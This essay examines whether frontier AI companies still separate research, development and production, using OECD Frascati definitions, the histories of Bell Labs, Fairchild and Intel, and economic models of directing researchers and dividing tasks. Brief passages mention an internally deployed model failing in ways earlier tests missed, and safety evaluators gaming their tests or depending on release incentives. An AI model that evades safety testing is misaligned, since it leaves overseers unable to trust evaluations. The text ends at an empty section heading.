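# Whether research and development are still separate at frontier AI companies

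## What research, development and production mean when the product is a trained model

Research and development (R&D) is the work a company does to learn new things and turn what it learns into new or better products. Production is making the finished product for sale. In most industries the two are easy to tell apart because they happen in different places. For example, physicists at Bell Labs, the research organisation of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. They could study it in one building, and a sister company, Western Electric, could make it in another.

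An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly while the model processes data. Engineers write the training program, but they don't specify the parameters beforehand, as they would the dimensions of a part to be made in a factory. The training run that produces the parameters is also the first full-size test of the ideas behind the model, so the resulting file is both the result of an experiment and a product the company can sell.

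Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. How far research, development and production have merged into one activity at these companies depends a good deal on what the three words mean. R&D has an official definition.

### How statisticians draw the lines

Statistical offices count R&D using the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which divides it into three types. Basic research is done mainly to learn about the foundations of things, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research is also done to gain new knowledge, but with a practical aim. Experimental development, the D in R&D, uses knowledge from research and practical experience to make new products or processes or improve existing ones, and it must also produce some new knowledge.

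Work counts as R&D only if it meets all five of the following criteria. It must be novel, which for a business means that the findings are new to the company and not already used in its industry. It must be creative, based on ideas that are not obvious. It must be uncertain, so that nobody can say exactly at the start what will come out, what it will cost or how long it will take. It must be systematic, with a plan, a budget and records. Its results must also be transferable or reproducible, so that another researcher could use them. A company may still keep its findings secret if it records them for its own researchers.

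The manual's examples, put together, follow a car from basic research to production. Studying how the properties of carbon fibres change with their position in a structure is basic research. Working out how to process the fibres very precisely on an industrial scale is applied research. If a carmaker then tries the material in a car it is designing, that is experimental development, because the tests may fail and the engineers will turn the results into recommendations for the rest of the project. They build prototypes, test them and fix what is wrong, and R&D ends once the tests come out well. Building more copies of the prototype is not R&D, even if research staff do it. Neither is making the first cars in a trial production run or tuning the welding equipment for speed.

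Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, states the cut-off rule plainly, drawing on an earlier edition of the manual. Work is R&D if its primary objective is to improve the product technically, but not if the product is "substantially set" and the objective is to develop markets, plan production or get a production system running smoothly. The 2015 edition acknowledges that the exact cut-off point is hard to fix, and leaves it to "engineering judgement" to decide when the work is no longer novel. If a production problem later requires new research, the manual counts that research as "feedback" R&D.

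Ideas do not necessarily travel in a straight line from science to factory, and the manual warns against reading its three types as a sequence. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, found that nobody had documented where this linear model came from, and argued that statistics are a main reason it survives. The historian David Edgerton, in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, remarked that no academic would want to be seen advocating it, although it is embedded in the histories. It is therefore fairer to compare an AI company with how real firms divided the work than with this model.

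### From an idea to a model on sale

Work on a new model begins with guesses, for instance that a different mixture of data will make the model better at mathematics. Researchers test a guess in an experimental run, which means training a model, usually a small one, to learn something and not to release it. If the guess is new and the outcome is uncertain, the run is R&D on any reading of the manual. Most such runs will be applied research or experimental development, because their aim is a better model.

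The company uses many such runs to settle on a recipe, which specifies the model's size, how its parts connect, what data it will learn from and how the training program will adjust its parameters. Small runs also let the company forecast some of the large run's results. The more accurate the forecast, the less of an experiment the large run is.

The next stage is pretraining, usually the longest, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, which they can test or go back to if something breaks. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet follow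 instructions reliably.

Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, a check on whether the answer is right. According to the same survey, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. This is closer to engineering a prototype than to running a factory. Gains in capability used to come largely from bigger models and more data, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. The final training run consists of the pretraining and post-training that lead to a released model.

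Staff evaluate the model throughout this process and after it, measuring what the model can do and testing whether it behaves badly or could help someone do harm. Developers also build a system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, filters and web access.

Next the company's own staff use the model, sometimes long before the public does and sometimes without any public release. Research can continue during this stage, called internal deployment, because ordinary use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes one such case. A limited group inside the company was using a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built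 new tests from the failures.

Releasing a model brings in customers, and developers use their feedback to update it. They can often do this by training the existing model further, without repeating pretraining, so the product keeps changing while it is on sale.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models "intended for deployment". OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. So OpenAI, at least, knows in advance which runs should yield a product, and it uses smaller runs to decide whether to go ahead. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment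 and external deployment, with no phase called production. Training the model that customers will eventually pay for appears to fall under research.

### Where the final training run belongs

Most of these steps are fairly easy to classify under the Frascati rules, but the final training run is hard to classify because two passages of the manual apply to it and lead to opposite answers.

The manual defines a prototype as an original model that has all the technical and performance characteristics of the new product. A newly trained AI model fits that definition. On this reading, the whole training run is R&D until testing is satisfactory, and production in the old sense has nearly disappeared because copying a file costs almost nothing.

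But the manual also discusses the first of a new line of nuclear power stations or icebreakers. Builders may use existing materials and technology for almost all of it, and often intend it from the start both for R&D and for generating power or breaking ice. The OECD wants statisticians to count as R&D only the extra costs that come from its experimental nature. If a final training run is like the power station, most of its cost is investment in capacity, and only the extra spending due to the untried recipe is R&D.

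Which comparison is better depends partly on what counts as the product. Many customers pay for answers, which the company computes one at a time on its chips. In that view, the model is the power station and the answers are the electricity. But the companies also name, price and advertise each model individually, as they would a product. The better comparison also depends on how much the company knows beforehand. The less certain it is how the model will turn out, the more the training run resembles building a prototype. If the forecasts from small runs are good, the run is more like building a power station.

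The OECD has started to address the problem in a draft annex to the manual, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), which goes through a machine-learning project stage by stage. Under the draft, building and training the model is in most cases "at best" experimental development, whatever practitioners call it, unless a separate project studies the model's features. The draft compares evaluation to phase 3 of a drug trial, the last before approval, and deployment to phase 4, which takes place after the drug is on the market and counts as R&D only if it leads to a further advance. It presumes most strongly that monitoring and maintenance are not R&D. By this standard, the internal use that OpenAI described in July would have a fair claim to be R&D, since the company learned something new from it and used that in the model's development.

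The draft is written for ordinary businesses. It assumes that practitioners will mostly take models from existing libraries, and its worked example is a fictional Australian company that uses satellite images to improve irrigation. But one of its tests also applies to frontier models. If a company writes software as part of a larger R&D project, and that software works as a standalone asset that earns revenue, the draft sets a presumption against counting its full cost as R&D. Anyone who defends a final training run as one experiment in a long research programme has to address this test, because a released model is meant to earn revenue.

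### Four claims and three questions

People who say that research and production have merged may mean any of four things:

1. They are the same activity. One training run both tests an idea and makes the product.
2. The same people do them.
3. The same budget pays for them, and nobody can say which part of it bought knowledge and which part bought a product.
4. They have the same output. The model is what the company learned as well as what it sells.

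One of these can be true without the others, and some are much weaker than they sound. For example, shared staff are weak evidence that research, development and production have merged. The OECD observes that a single unit with essentially the same staff sometimes does all three types of R&D, and that small mechanical engineering firms usually have no R&D department and do the work under the heading "design and drawing". Nobody concludes from this that such a firm's production work is research.

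Shared budgets are not new either, since organisations that run large defence and aerospace projects often cannot separate R&D from their other spending. A company may also be able to divide its budget but prefer not to. Amazon has told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that any line between its R&D and its other development work would be imprecise, and it publishes no R&D figure. But the OECD points out that Amazon's published accounts mention R&D tax credits, so the company must have drawn a line for the tax authorities.

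The claim about activity is the strongest of the four and the one that AI companies might be the first to bear out at this scale. Experimental runs are the natural evidence to check it against. If most of what a company learns comes from runs whose models it never sells, then research is still a separate activity, and the company applies the results in the final training run. As for output, a training run produces not only parameters but also measurements, records of what went wrong and a better idea of what to try next. If staff can write these down and use them on a different model, the run has produced knowledge as well as a product, even if the knowledge never leaves the company.

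Three questions depend on whether these claims are right. The first is what happens to basic research, since work with no application in view may struggle to get computing time at a company whose largest experiments also have to be products. The second is whether the teams that judge a model's safety can be independent of the people who gain from its release, in whom they report to, what money and access they have, what they can stop and what they may publish. It is harder to see how they could be if the research they do and the product they judge are the same thing. The third is whether "lab", which people inside and outside the industry still call these companies, is the right word, since it suggests a place where the main business is finding things out.

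## How Bell Labs divided the work and how Intel put it back together

Most of the staff at Bell Labs developed products, although many people remember it as a place where scientists did research and another company turned the results into products. In *Memories*, Noll (2015), an engineer there in the 1960s, calls Bell Labs "primarily a development organization". Western Electric took over only once a design was ready for the factory. The boundary between the two companies therefore separated development from production, while research and development were departments of the same company.

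Bell Labs and Western Electric both belonged to the Bell System, the telephone monopoly that AT&T controlled until an antitrust case broke it up in 1984. AT&T and its subsidiaries provided local and long-distance service, and Western Electric made the telephones, switches and other equipment. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs, which grew out of Western Electric's engineering department and drew most of its staff from there when it opened in 1925.

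### How much of Bell Labs was research

By Noll's count, about 6 percent of the staff worked in the research department, or roughly 850 of the 14,000 people at Bell Labs in 1965. Research took about 12 percent of the budget, and some of that money went to advanced development departments that did research of their own. Alfred MacRae, who directed integrated circuit development at Bell Labs, put the research department at 10 percent in the foreword to Noll's book.

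Other counts vary about as much. MIT Technology Review reported in 1998 that about 1,300 of some 24,000 staff worked in research, or a little over 5 percent. By then Bell Labs belonged to Lucent, an equipment maker that AT&T had spun off. Gilliam's *How did places like Bell Labs know* gives a range of 7 to 18 percent for basic researchers, depending on the year and the former manager asked. These figures count different things, but in all of them research is less than a fifth of Bell Labs.

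Mervin Kelly, president of Bell Labs from 1951 to 1959, thought most companies could profitably spend at least 10 percent of their R&D budgets on basic research. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975), a memoir by an engineer who had worked under him, quotes this advice. Noll's 12 percent covers all kinds of research, so Bell Labs may not have spent a much larger share on basic research than Kelly recommended for other companies.

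Western Electric paid for most of the development, which cost far more than research. In the mid-1960s the Bell System spent about 2.8 percent of its revenue on R&D, including about 0.3 percent on research. AT&T could afford this because it was a regulated monopoly, allowed to build what MIT Technology Review called a "research tax" into every phone call and sale. Even so, Kelly twice offered AT&T's president his resignation because he thought important work was short of money, and both times he got the money.

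Bell's managers could therefore say roughly what research cost them. But some development departments had their own applied research groups, and Noll admits that the labels blurred together in practice.

### Kelly's three areas

Kelly was a physicist who had worked on the research, development and manufacture of vacuum tubes, the amplifiers of the day, before he became director of research in 1936. He described the technical work at Bell Labs as three areas:

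1. Research and fundamental development built up a stock of new knowledge, materials and methods. Fundamental development meant learning enough about a discovery to make it usable, before anybody designed a particular product around it.
2. Systems engineering decided which new equipment to develop, what it should do, what it should cost and broadly how it should work.
3. Specific development designed that equipment, following the systems engineers' plan.

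Systems engineering had about 10 percent of the scientific and technical staff, so at times as many people worked out what to build as did basic research. Its staff came from research, development and telephone operations, since they had to know both what the researchers had found and what the network needed. Kelly set up systems engineering under that name in 1948 and gave its staff a part in running projects as well as planning them. Some thought this made them responsible for controlling development.

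A development project went through three stages. Engineers first built a laboratory model. After testing and changing it, they built a preproduction model and tried it out in the field. Then they drew up the final design, which Western Electric manufactured. Under the OECD's rules, production starts at about the point where Western Electric took over.

Kelly grouped fundamental development with research because he could not schedule either. Nobody could predict whether or when a really new idea would yield a useful device. Specific development, however, followed a schedule.

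Kelly also thought that research should come before development, not alongside it. His example was Nike, an antiaircraft missile that Bell Labs developed for the US military. An initial study found that engineers already knew enough to build everything except one part of the radar. Bell Labs took on the project only after researchers had solved the radar problem. The finished missile met the requirements and stayed close to the original plan.

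Kelly, who had managed both research and development, argued directly against merging them. He said he knew of other large military projects where people had mixed research and exploration with specific development, probably to gain time. "Actually, time has been lost," he said. But in the remarks that Pierce quotes, Kelly did not name the projects or say how much time they had lost, and he was defending his own arrangement. Nike was also a favourable case, because the study could identify the missing knowledge beforehand. Finishing the research first is harder when people can only find out what is missing by building the system.

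### From the first transistor to the factory

The transistor shows how the system worked. A transistor uses a weak electrical signal to control a stronger current, so it can amplify a telephone call or act as a switch. Telephone exchanges in the 1930s used electromechanical relays, which were expensive to maintain. Kelly hoped to replace them with switches that had no moving parts, long before anyone knew how to make one.

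According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, Kelly set up a small group in 1938 that could choose its own problems in semiconductors, the materials used to make transistors. In 1940 he told his superiors that the work would bring no immediate results for the business. In 1945 he reorganised physical research around solid-state physics and formed small teams that mixed disciplines. William Shockley's team included the theorist John Bardeen, the experimentalist Walter Brattain, a chemist and a circuit expert.

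Shockley's first design for an amplifier didn't work. Bardeen worked out that electric charges were getting trapped at the surface of the semiconductor. The team then built a device that used this effect and demonstrated the first experimental transistor in late 1947.

Kelly immediately formed a fundamental development group to learn what engineers would need to know to design transistors for many different uses. Such groups took researchers who preferred development and promising graduates in applied science. Engineers in specific development could then design transistors for particular pieces of telephone equipment, and Western Electric could manufacture them. One manager remembered work on the transistor in 1949 as "another one of those crummy jobs", with a lot of overtime.

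Kelly gave the job of developing the invention to another manager and left Shockley free to continue his research. In 1949 Shockley contributed the junction transistor, which was sturdier than the original and became a standard type. This is probably the best evidence for Kelly's policy, since Bell Labs got a better device from research while other people were still developing the first one.

The transistor is weaker evidence for basic research in the OECD's sense, because the researchers had an application in mind. They worked in a separate department but knew what the company needed. Shockley credited Kelly's encouragement to look for devices useful in the telephone business. James Fisk, a later president of Bell Labs, saw "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business".

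### Why Kelly kept research apart, and how he connected it

Kelly wanted basic research in industry to have "complete segregation into a single organizational unit", or at most to share a unit with closely related applied research. He thought that good industrial researchers had to be as able as good university researchers and needed the same freedoms, and that only an expert in research could decide on their programmes and pay. He told the Royal Society in London in 1950 that scientists who took on even fundamental development would tend to lose touch with their field, and that in time many would stop being productive in research.

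The freedom had limits. In 1932, before Kelly ran research, Karl Jansky was tracing the sources of static on transatlantic radio calls when he found that some of it came from space. This was the start of radio astronomy, but management barred him from pursuing it because it was not Bell's business. *Business Week* wrote in 1954 that the researchers' freedom was partly illusory, because Bell chose and trained people who would want to do what it needed. Pierce had found the freedom bewildering when he arrived. His managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and left him alone, which he later called close to "cruel and unusual punishment". He learned what was useful by talking to people.

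Kelly's system depended on a lot of this talking. Gilliam found that researchers had one firm rule, never to refuse a request for help from the people doing applied work. Bell Labs also sent some engineers and scientists to work at a telephone company for a few months so they could see the equipment in use. During the Second World War, Pierce met many of the people from Western Electric who would make what he and his colleagues devised, and he said this influenced what research they did. He thought a research institute with no ties to teaching, manufacturing or operations would be "terribly sterile".

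Although Kelly is a good authority for keeping research apart, he wanted the last part of development as close to production as he could get it. In 1943 he outlined a plan for branch laboratories, and Bell Labs eventually opened laboratories for final development at Western Electric's manufacturing sites, where the engineers who finished a design could work next to the people who would make it. Pierce thought this important because it tied development to manufacturing and gave the branches some independence. Kelly called the whole chain from research to manufacture a single entity, "organized creative technology".

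Pierce admired all this but doubted that it would work without someone like Kelly in charge. He warned that under poor leadership, research can easily drift away from the organisation's purpose, the rest of the organisation can easily ignore research, and systems engineers can lose touch with both research and manufacturing. He also pointed out that Bell Labs had unusually steady support because AT&T sold a service and did not have to compete in a market for products. He thought Kelly might have overestimated the amount of research that industry would do in future.

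Events after the 1984 breakup support Pierce's point about money. Bell Labs still had a separate research department, but that was not enough to protect research once its parent company lost its monopoly and had to compete. From the early 1990s, about half the researchers worked on joint projects with the business units, with milestones and timetables, and managers cut back on robotics and on physics that seemed unlikely to help the business. Some long-range work survived. In 1998 the company still employed an astrophysicist who mapped dark matter and a biologist who studied how slugs remember smells.

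### Fairchild's laboratory and its factory

Bell Labs did not get all the benefit of its own research. Riordan (2007) explains in *From Bell Labs to Silicon Valley* that it had originated almost all the silicon technology behind the microchip, but engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented the microchip itself. This had legal as well as organisational causes. A 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its transistor patents and stay out of the computer business, and Bell Labs shared its results with licensees.

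Much of the knowledge reached California through Shockley, who left Bell Labs in 1955 to start his own company. There he tried a crude way of merging research and production, telling a group of his scientists to set up a production line and run it themselves, not just direct it. Gordon Moore, a chemist and one of the company's young scientists, recalled in *The Accidental Entrepreneur* that this "didn't go over especially well", because the product was still in the early stages of development. Moore had plenty of other complaints about Shockley, who ran a secret project and wanted the staff to take lie detector tests, so the production line was at most part of the trouble.

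Moore and seven colleagues, including the physicist Robert Noyce, left in 1957 and founded Fairchild. None of them knew how to run a company, so they hired an experienced general manager, Ed Baldwin. He taught them to keep manufacturing separate from the development laboratory, because getting something to work once there is completely different from specifying a process a factory can repeat. Fairchild's engineers recorded their recipes in a thick book. Baldwin and several others took the recipes with them when they left to start a competing company.

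At first the separate laboratory did well, and Fairchild got two of the industry's most important inventions from it to customers. Jean Hoerni, another of the founders, thought of leaving a layer of oxide on the silicon to protect the transistor, when the usual practice was to strip it off. He made working prototypes in March 1959, and within months Moore and Noyce decided to switch the production lines to his method. A development group then spent nearly two years turning Noyce's plan for an integrated circuit (a whole circuit on one piece of silicon) into a product, and Fairchild announced the first ones in March 1961.

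As Fairchild's manufacturing staff became more competent, Moore, who ran the laboratory, found them less willing to treat his people as the experts. His example was a new kind of transistor called MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor). The laboratory learned to make stable MOS devices but had great difficulty getting the detailed instructions across to manufacturing. New technology moved more easily to the companies that former employees were starting than to Fairchild's own factory.

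The details of MOS help to explain why. *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology* (Moore, 1998) describes how the first devices worked but did not stay stable. The researchers noticed by chance that devices with molybdenum parts were much more stable than those with aluminium parts. They had been depositing the aluminium with a hot tungsten filament and the molybdenum with an electron beam. When they used the beam for aluminium as well, those devices also became much more stable. They eventually traced the problem to impurities, especially sodium, from the filament. A factory could follow nearly the whole recipe and still make unstable devices because of how it heated the metal.

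In the 1998 article, Moore said the main reason Fairchild never became a major seller of MOS devices was its great success with an older type of circuit, rather than the gap between laboratory and factory. The company was expanding fast to keep its lead in the older circuits, and MOS needed special care in places where they did not. Several of the people who understood MOS best had also left to start companies. The two explanations are compatible, since the managers of a busy, successful factory have little reason to listen to researchers. But together the explanations make it doubtful that organising the company differently would have saved Fairchild's position.

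### Intel does without a separate laboratory

Moore and Noyce left Fairchild and founded Intel in 1968, partly because the board of Fairchild's parent company was about to pass Noyce over for chief executive and Moore expected the new management to change the company. According to Intel's account of its founding, both men also thought the parent company was reinvesting too little of the profit in research and development.

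Intel's founders decided not to set up a separate laboratory, to avoid repeating the trouble with transfer. Over the years, the company tried various arrangements to move new processes from development into manufacturing as efficiently as possible. Moore said that it did this "even at a sacrifice in efficiency" in development or manufacturing alone. He accepted that an engineer in a dedicated laboratory might develop a process faster, and that a factory might run more smoothly if nobody used it to prepare for the next process. He thought the company as a whole would still benefit.

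Intel merged development and manufacturing less completely than Shockley had on his production line. Moore still spoke of them as two processes, with a transfer between them. But Intel designed its development work from the start to fit the factory, so there was less to transfer.

Intel's first big success came from a version of MOS in which a film of silicon replaced one of the metal parts. The founders expected to have five years before larger companies caught up, and they had seven. Moore attributed this to concentrating on one technology while the larger companies were busy with their main business, and to luck in choosing a problem of the right difficulty. He did not credit Intel's lack of a separate laboratory, although it probably helped that the people solving the problems worked for the factory that needed the answers.

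Moore credited the arrangement with reducing the number of employees who left to start companies. Intel developed only what it meant to manufacture, so it was not left with technology and ideas it had no place for. The drawback is that ideas a company has no place for sometimes start new industries. Employees still left, and Moore complained in the 1980s, in *Entrepreneurship and Innovation*, that a start-up had taken everyone at Intel who knew a particular operating system. He blamed an excess of venture capital.

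Intel's arrangement had no equivalent of Kelly's first area, and in its early years the company could rely on research that others had paid for. Scientists at Bell Labs had announced a working MOS transistor in 1960, and researchers at Fairchild had spent years finding out how to make such devices stable. Moore acknowledged that start-ups rarely invent new technologies but find new ways to exploit them, and he thought that their ideas and people typically came from large companies with extensive R&D.

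By the late 1990s Moore could see the large company laboratories shrinking. In *Keynote Address*, he told a conference that fundamental research was needed as urgently as ever, but that companies found it hard to justify because they rarely captured the benefits. He said it would have to come from universities and government laboratories, and he preferred universities because "even if the research fails, you still get the students". The industry already had the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which developed new technologies at universities, and SEMATECH, a consortium that concentrated on manufacturing.

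So Intel merged development with production and left much of the basic research to other institutions. An AI company can likewise look fully merged from the inside and still depend on outside ideas. If every company in an industry is organised this way, somebody else has to pay for the basic research.

### How far the comparison goes

The contrast between Bell Labs and Intel is less clear when the two companies that came between them are included. Shockley put his scientists on a production line, and his company failed. Fairchild had a separate laboratory both when it brought out the integrated circuit and when it missed the market for MOS. Companies have succeeded and failed both with separate laboratories and without them, so that choice alone cannot explain the results.

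The companies also faced different markets. Bell Labs could begin work on lasers and optical systems in the 1950s and wait until the 1980s for a national fibre-optic network, because AT&T expected to run the telephone system throughout. Intel earned 80 percent of its 1997 revenue from products that had not been on sale when the year began, so it would have found it hard to copy Kelly's approach even if it had wanted to. Most of the testimony comes from Kelly, Moore and people who worked with them, who were describing successful companies and, in Kelly's and Moore's case, their own decisions.

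The histories show at least two gaps to close, one between research and development and one between development and production. At Bell Labs, Kelly kept research apart and put final development next to the factory. At Intel, Moore and Noyce went further in joining development to production, but they did not bring a Bell-style research department into the factory. Neither company is a precedent for a single activity that is research, development and production at once.

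The products also differ. Bell Labs and Intel had to turn a device that worked once into a process that would make it millions of times, and Fairchild got stuck at this step. An AI company can copy a finished model for almost nothing. Its nearest equivalent to Fairchild's problem comes earlier, in getting a recipe that worked in small experimental runs to work in a final training run. If the same researchers do both, they don't have to hand the recipe to anyone else, so the main reason Moore gave for doing without a separate laboratory hardly applies.

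## Why a company would separate or merge research and development

Kelly and Moore chose opposite arrangements, and both argued mainly from experience. Economists have tried to explain more generally when a company gains from paying for research, from letting researchers choose their own problems, and from giving research and product work to different people. These are separate decisions, so a good theory of one doesn't explain the others.

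### Why companies spend too little on basic research

The economist Richard Nelson gave the classic argument in 1959. A company weighs the cost of research against what it expects to earn from the results, but others often get much of the benefit. This is especially true of basic research, because nobody can predict where the results will be useful, and it may well be in someone else's business. Nelson therefore expected companies with many kinds of products to pay for most of industry's basic research.

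In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons why private companies would invest too little in research. First, research is risky, and nobody can sensibly insure a company against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. Second, the results are hard to sell and to keep within the company. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Employees also take what they know to other companies. Third, any number of people can use the same information without using it up, so society gains most if it is free, but then the company that paid for the research earns nothing from it.

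Suppose a company runs elaborate tests and finds that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might cover uses of that metal. But the finding may also lead another inventor to test similar metals, and in principle that inventor should pay the company too, as should anyone who benefits from the second discovery. Arrow thought no workable patent law could charge for such indirect benefits. The problem is most extreme for basic research, since its results are useful only in further research.

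This argument applies only partly to frontier AI companies. A discovery about training can improve a general-purpose model at many tasks at once, which gives the company something like the breadth Nelson had in mind. The company can also keep the discovery secret for a while, but a researcher who joins a competitor takes it with them, as Fairchild's engineers did with their recipes.

Some companies have paid for basic research anyway. Private enterprises did more than 22 percent of it in the United States from 1993 to 1997. In a 1990 paper, *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why companies fund this work. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, people doing applied work sometimes make basic discoveries by accident, as Jansky did when he traced radio static to space. A company also needs its own researchers to stay in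 touch with the scientific community and use what others find.

But if outsiders produce enough useful research, a company may decide to do less of its own. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, report that basic and applied research fell from 28 percent of American corporate R&D in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015. They think universities and start-ups increasingly supplied inventions that large companies had once made themselves. Companies also came to cite fewer of their own papers in their patents and more papers from elsewhere.

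All this may explain how much research a company does, but not why researchers should have their own department or institution. A government could simply pay companies to do more research.

### When it pays to direct scientists

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers a reason unrelated to who captures the benefits. Scientists like to choose their own problems and methods, and will work for less if they can. A company has to pay them more, but it can tell them what to do. The paper examines when that control is worth the higher pay.

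In the model, a project has several stages, and there is a product to sell only if they all succeed. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the project on to the next stage, or an alternative that has no chance of doing so. Scientists find out which approach they prefer only after they have studied the problem. The comparison depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the practical approach succeeds.
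- α is the chance that a free scientist prefers the practical approach.
- *R* is the wage that a free scientist accepts.
- *z* is the extra pay that would make up for having to take the less attractive approach.
- *N* is the value of reaching the next stage or, at the last stage, the value of the product.

A free scientist takes the practical approach with probability α, so the expected gain from employing one is α*pN* − *R*. Directed scientists always take it, but they know when they accept the job that there is a 1 − α chance of having to do work they would rather not do, so they ask for an extra (1 − α)*z*. The expected gain from employing one is then *pN* − *R* − (1 − α)*z*.

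Direction therefore adds (1 − α)*pN* to the expected value of the work and (1 − α)*z* to the wage bill. The factor 1 − α cancels, so direction is profitable whenever *pN* is greater than *z*, regardless of α. If scientists nearly always choose the useful approach anyway, direction adds little value, but it also adds little to the wage bill because they rarely mind it.

For example, suppose the practical approach has a 0.5 chance of success, a free scientist would choose it with probability 0.6, and a directed scientist costs $0.5 million more to employ. Directing the scientist to take the practical approach raises the chance of success from 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) to 0.5. That increase of 0.2 is worth more than the extra pay if the next stage is worth more than $2.5 million.

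Working backwards from the product shows where a whole project crosses this line. The table does this for a four-stage project with a $10 million product. It sets the ordinary wage *R* at zero, as the paper often does for simplicity. The value of reaching each stage is the better of the two results at that stage.

| Stage | Value of succeeding ($ million) | Expected gain if directed | Expected gain if free |
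|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | 10.00 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 1.75 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 1 (first) | 0.53 | −0.24 | 0.16 |

Scientists should be free in the first two stages and take direction in the last two. Directed research would lose money at the first stage. Aghion and colleagues prove that it is never best to direct scientists first and free them later, even if the chance of success varies from stage to stage, because a project gains value as it nears completion. In their model, "basic" means far from a product, whereas the OECD defines basic research as having no application in view.

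They also prove that the switch comes at an earlier stage when the product is more valuable. In the example, direction pays from the second stage if the product is worth $20 million, and from the first if it is worth $40 million.

The paper does not discuss frontier AI companies, but its result can be applied to them. If a better model could earn billions of dollars, managers have a reason to direct even research that is many steps from release, while a company with a smaller market would leave such research to the researchers. Product managers could therefore come to control research because the product had become so valuable, even if the scientific work had not changed.

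Computing costs strengthen this argument. The model includes only wages, but one can add computing costs to *R* if each stage needs the same amount of computing whoever chooses the approach. Directed research is still the better choice above $2.5 million in the example. Below that value, a free scientist's work is worth at most $0.75 million before costs. So if the ordinary wage and computing together cost more than $0.75 million a stage, free research loses money even at the values where it would be better than directed research. Under the model, free research is then worthwhile only where experiments are cheap. A company might let its researchers do what they like with small runs but control the large ones closely.

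### Whether a company can promise freedom

In the basic model, only a university can offer freedom, because a company's managers can always change their minds after hiring someone. But 3M and Google apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own research, and Aghion and colleagues extend the model to cover this. In the extended model, managers must make an effort to find out which approach is better, and if they don't, the scientists do as they please. Managers make more effort when the next stage is more valuable, so they control scientists more as a project nears completion.

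Kelly's separate research department was arguably meant to make such a promise believable inside a company, but the terms changed after the 1984 breakup.

Freedom is worth more if the alternative approach sometimes starts a new line of research. Suppose that in the four-stage example it has a 0.1 chance of leading to new projects worth $15 million in total. That adds $1.5 million to the cost of forbidding it, and the point at which directing scientists benefits society rises from $2.5 million to $5.5 million. Scientists should now be free in the third stage too. But the model assumes that the new projects are too far from a product for a company to pursue, so a company would direct the third stage as before. Intel's policy of developing only what it meant to manufacture had the same drawback.

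Higher pay can also lead a company to hire fewer scientists. In one of the paper's examples, an eight-stage project has a 7.8 percent chance of success if it moves from academia to a company at the best time. If it moves as soon as any company will take it, the chance is 4.4 percent, because the company hires so few people for the early stages. The size of this gap depends heavily on the assumption that academic scientists cost nothing.

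Stern, an economist, found this pay premium in biology. He compared offers made to the same new PhDs, and jobs with less scientific freedom paid roughly 20 to 30 percent more. The figure may not hold for AI researchers, because many of them may want to work on the largest models anyway. A company would then have to pay very little extra to direct their work.

### Giving one team two jobs

Even a company that directs all its research has to decide who does what. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus changes which tasks these employees work on as well as how hard they work. Their main example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and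 clear writing.

The paper proves a strong version of this for a building contractor. The customer can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. Time spent on one leaves less for the other, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Under these assumptions, any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed, so the customer does best to pay a fixed price.

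An employer with two workers can also divide the tasks between them. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that each task should be the responsibility of only one worker. One job should contain the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should contain those that are easiest to measure and have stronger bonuses. This is true even if the workers are equally good at everything.

At a frontier AI company, the same team might have to release a model and find out why it works. Managers can soon see whether the team met the release date, how the model scored on tests and how much it earns, but they may not know for years whether an explanation of its behaviour was right. If promotions depend on releases, the team has a reason to put off studying the model. The company could reward releases less, or it could give that research to other people.

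The problem is worse for a team that has to both ship a model and judge its safety. In the two-task model, the tasks compete only for the worker's time. A safety judgement can also stop the release that would earn the team its reward, so the argument for separate jobs is stronger than in the original paper. But formally separating the jobs is not enough if the judges own shares that will gain value from the release. Paying them by the number of tests they complete would not help either, since they might run many easy tests and miss the dangerous behaviour.

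The theory gives less support to separating research from development. If working on one task makes the other easier, a reward for the first can encourage both. People who have just trained a model may need less effort than anyone else to find out why it works. Holmstrom and Milgrom deliberately left such advantages out of their analysis of how to divide jobs.

### What a company loses by keeping research apart

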